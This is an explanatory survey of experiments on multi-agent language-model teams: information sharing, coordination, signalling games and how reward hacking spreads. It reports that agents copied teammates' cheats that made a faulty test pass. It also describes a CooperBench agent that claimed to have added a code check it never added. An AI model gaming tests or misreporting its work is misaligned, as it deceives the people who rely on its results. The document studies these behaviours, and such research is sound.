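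Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67%. People have the same difficulty, though perhaps less severely. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% with all the facts, while GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% and 73.3%. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of many such studies of people, which found that groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone already knows than facts only one member holds.

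To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues changed how the discussion worked on 18 of the tasks:

| What the agents do | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discuss while an extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| State every fact in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

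The agents nearly always chose correctly once every fact had been shared, so they failed mainly by not sharing facts. The third row is for a short protocol in which, for two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the evidence and votes. The gains in the table are probably larger than they would be on the whole benchmark, because free discussion went unusually badly on these 18 tasks. For comparison, GPT-4.1 averaged 32% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks.

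Asking agents to share information worked less well than making them share it. On the three tasks that people also tried, an instruction to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 47%. Larger groups also gained less from discussion. It added 35 percentage points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven, although the tasks differed between group sizes.

These agents share a goal and can message each other freely, so they could match a single fully informed agent by agreeing to state everything they know. HiddenBench's agents have no such agreement and don't know the information structure, so they can't tell which of their facts the others lack. The rule that forces them to disclose everything takes the place of that agreement.

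### Agents that have the facts and still get it wrong

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets harder problems than combining a few sentences about a bridge. Each agent holds an equal share of the data needed to calculate an answer. The 30 tasks range from finding the largest number to sorting a long list, and every agent has to submit the complete answer. Teams of 2 to 100 agents communicated by direct message, broadcast or shared files.

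On average, 36.9% of agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 submitted the right answer, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next. All three are open models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. For GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers also gave all the data to one agent:

| Agents in the team | Simple totals: one agent | Simple totals: team | Sorting and similar: one agent | Sorting and similar: team |
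|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |

The single agent also gets worse down the table because the amount of data grows with the team.

The researchers then classified about 300 runs by their faults, and a run could have more than one. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 others. In 30%, the agents submitted conflicting answers. In 29%, agents had received all the data and still calculated wrongly, in one case giving 619 instead of 620.

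Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but can't combine what they receive. Their counts fit better with failures of both communication and combination being common, because the most common fault was stopping before all the data had arrived. They also point out that many wrong answers were partly right, but missing data can produce a partly right answer as easily as bad arithmetic can. Unlike the agents in HiddenBench, these agents knew that others held data they needed, yet many didn't wait for it.

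### Two programmers, with and without messages

In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents each had to add a different new feature to the same program. Each agent worked on its own copy and couldn't see its partner's assignment or edits. The researchers then merged the changes and tested both features. Over 652 tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features.

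A single agent has more information than either partner, but it also has only one plan, so this gap doesn't measure the value of information. Comparing pairs that could send messages with pairs that couldn't comes closer. Messages reduced conflicting edits for four of the five models but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents divided the lines successfully but never mentioned the parameter values that both features depended on.

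The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why the messages hadn't helped:

- In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan and worked as if the partner would not carry it out.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- In 26%, communication itself broke down, for example because an agent ignored a question.

So the largest group of failures occurred because agents did not use information they had received. The broken promises are like the reservoir example in which the first agent pumps out 5 instead of the agreed 3. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported adding it, but the check was missing. Its partner had no access to the code and relied on the report. A log of actual edits would have shown that the check had not been added.

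In CooperBench, each agent's task is to get its own feature into the merged program, but the pair succeeds only if both features work, so the agents don't quite have a common goal. They also start without an agreed plan, though they run the same model.

Later results suggest that better organisation can close much of the gap. *Relic* (2026) describes a system that organises two agents as equals, with no permanent leader. In a comparison on 47 of CooperBench's pairs, with Claude Opus 4.6 used throughout, ordinary partners succeeded on 13, a single agent on 26 and the organised partners on 28. The organised partners did clearly better than the ordinary ones, but their result is too close to the single agent's to separate the two. On a larger set of 469 pairs, the system succeeded on 79%, so the original 25% is no longer a good guide to what coding agents can do together.

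### Central and decentralised teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Their 260 configurations covered nine models and six benchmarks, and every design had the same total computing budget. Average success rates were:

| Design | Financial analysis | Crafting in Minecraft | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
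| One agent | 35% | 57% | 47% |
| Separate agents that send no messages to each other | about 55% | 17% | 37% |
| Agents that all talk to one another | 61% | 33% | 48% |
| Agents that talk only to a coordinator | 63% | 28% | 46% |
| A coordinator and some direct messages | 60% | 35% | 45% |

Averaged over all the tasks, a central coordinator made almost no difference. The results depended on whether the work divided naturally. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while another read company filings, but in Minecraft each step depended on the one before. One Minecraft team assigned an agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

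The agents shared a task and could all use the same tools, so none of them started with private facts. They came to know different things only by looking in different places. Sending messages also used computing that the agents could have used for reasoning. The study therefore provides more evidence about dividing work than about dividing information.

Kim and colleagues report that separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong results. Separate agents failed on 63% of tasks, coordinated teams on 54% and single agents on 53%. A coordinator that checked the others' work helped, but it didn't reduce failures fourfold.

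Two of the paper's other conclusions are also shaky. The first is that extra messages stop helping at about 0.39 per turn, but the fitted curve predicts 33% success for the design in the last row, which achieved 45%. The second is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule fits 15 of 16 cases on two of the benchmarks, but the statistical term that represents it is no longer significant when the analysis allows for having only six benchmarks.

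### Do agents signal through their actions?

In 2001, researchers trained neural networks on Witsenhausen's problem, and the networks learned to signal by moving the water to distinct levels. The researchers trained both agents' policies together, so the second agent could learn what the first one's levels meant. Signaling through actions is harder in less controlled settings. The survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained agents can do it but often do worse than agents with a message channel. An observer has to learn which changes are signals and which are side effects.

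*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that had agreed on nothing beforehand. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light with no penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, with a penalty of 5. Either agent can also end the game for a small reward.

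If the agents had agreed on what the light means, they would earn 10 every time. Without an agreement, Bob would misread the light half the time and they would average 0, so Alice should pay to remove the wall and secure 5. Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as naturally meaning a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning a dog. Several models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information.

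More information about the partner made some of these agents perform worse. GPT-5.2 originally removed the wall in about 75% of trials. When the researchers told it that its partner was another copy of itself, the rate fell to about 5%, and the model switched the light on regardless of the animal. It apparently relied on the copy to share its convention, but it had no consistent convention.

Agents given a written principle to avoid arbitrary conventions always removed the wall, which solved this problem. In other games, the same principle kept agents from building a useful convention as they played.

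The agents did better when a signal had an obvious meaning. In a small card game, agents that wrote their policies as code earned nearly the maximum by matching letters to numbers in order. In another game, language-model agents reliably found "self-explaining deviations", which are actions so odd that a partner can make sense of them only as signals, but two standard reinforcement learning methods, MAPPO and QMIX, did not find them. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) gives early evidence that in the full card game Hanabi, teams combining a stronger and a weaker language model score between what each achieves with copies of itself, unlike most separately trained reinforcement learning agents.

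These games are close to the standard team model, with one shared reward and rules that everyone knows, and lack only the agreed joint policy. But the light only carries a signal, so it is more like a one-bit message than like pumping water. There is much less evidence on whether language-model agents adjust actions that are useful in themselves to inform one another, as the first agent does in Witsenhausen's reservoir.

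### How one accepted cheat spreads

In the experiments so far, agents mostly exchanged true and relevant facts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, on what happens when agents see a teammate break a rule.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Its instructions were to give the tests no special treatment and to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the measure of success. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the automatic check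 had accepted that code.

Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Live teammates had written those records. In most later experiments, Vaid planted the cheat and changed one detail at a time, which gives stronger evidence about causes:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
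|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat | 64% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, and an honest agent's warning | 82% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But rejecting a cheat clearly didn't stop other agents from copying it, and a warning worked much better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. With two warnings and no label, only 2 of 80 agents cheated.

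Cheating also spread through 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours, and each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, the rate was 44%, compared with 2% among the rest. These two rates are weaker evidence of causation than the planted records, because most neighbours were live agents whose behaviour was not controlled. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

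The habit didn't always last. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, which kept both problems in one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record.

The models also differed greatly. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without it. The same change took gpt-5.6-terra's rate to 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. About 80% of agents ran gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the headline figures may not apply to other models or other kinds of task.

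### Why more information can hurt

Vaid's findings are consistent with the rule that extra information can't worsen the best result a team can achieve. Whenever the record changed, the agents reacted as their training disposed them to, rather than working out a new joint policy.

The common-goal assumption is also in doubt. The instructions put the rule first, but an agent whose main goal is to get its code accepted does not share the goal of the person who wrote them. A teammate's working cheat is useful information for that agent because it helps the agent reach its goal. Information about scoring can also lead agents to cheat, even when they have no cheat to copy. When agents with an empty record read one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

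Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and both could be true. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why labels matter so much. A cheat also shows them a method that works, which would explain why they copied even rejected ones.

Whether agents should share everything depends on the kind of information. Giving every agent all the information raised accuracy above 90% on HiddenBench tasks, but in a team like Vaid's it would show every cheat to every agent. A designer could share facts freely and be more careful with examples of other agents' work. Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

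Even the best of these results doesn't guarantee safety. An agent that cheats in none of 84 trials could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a network of 256 such agents would produce about nine cheats per round.
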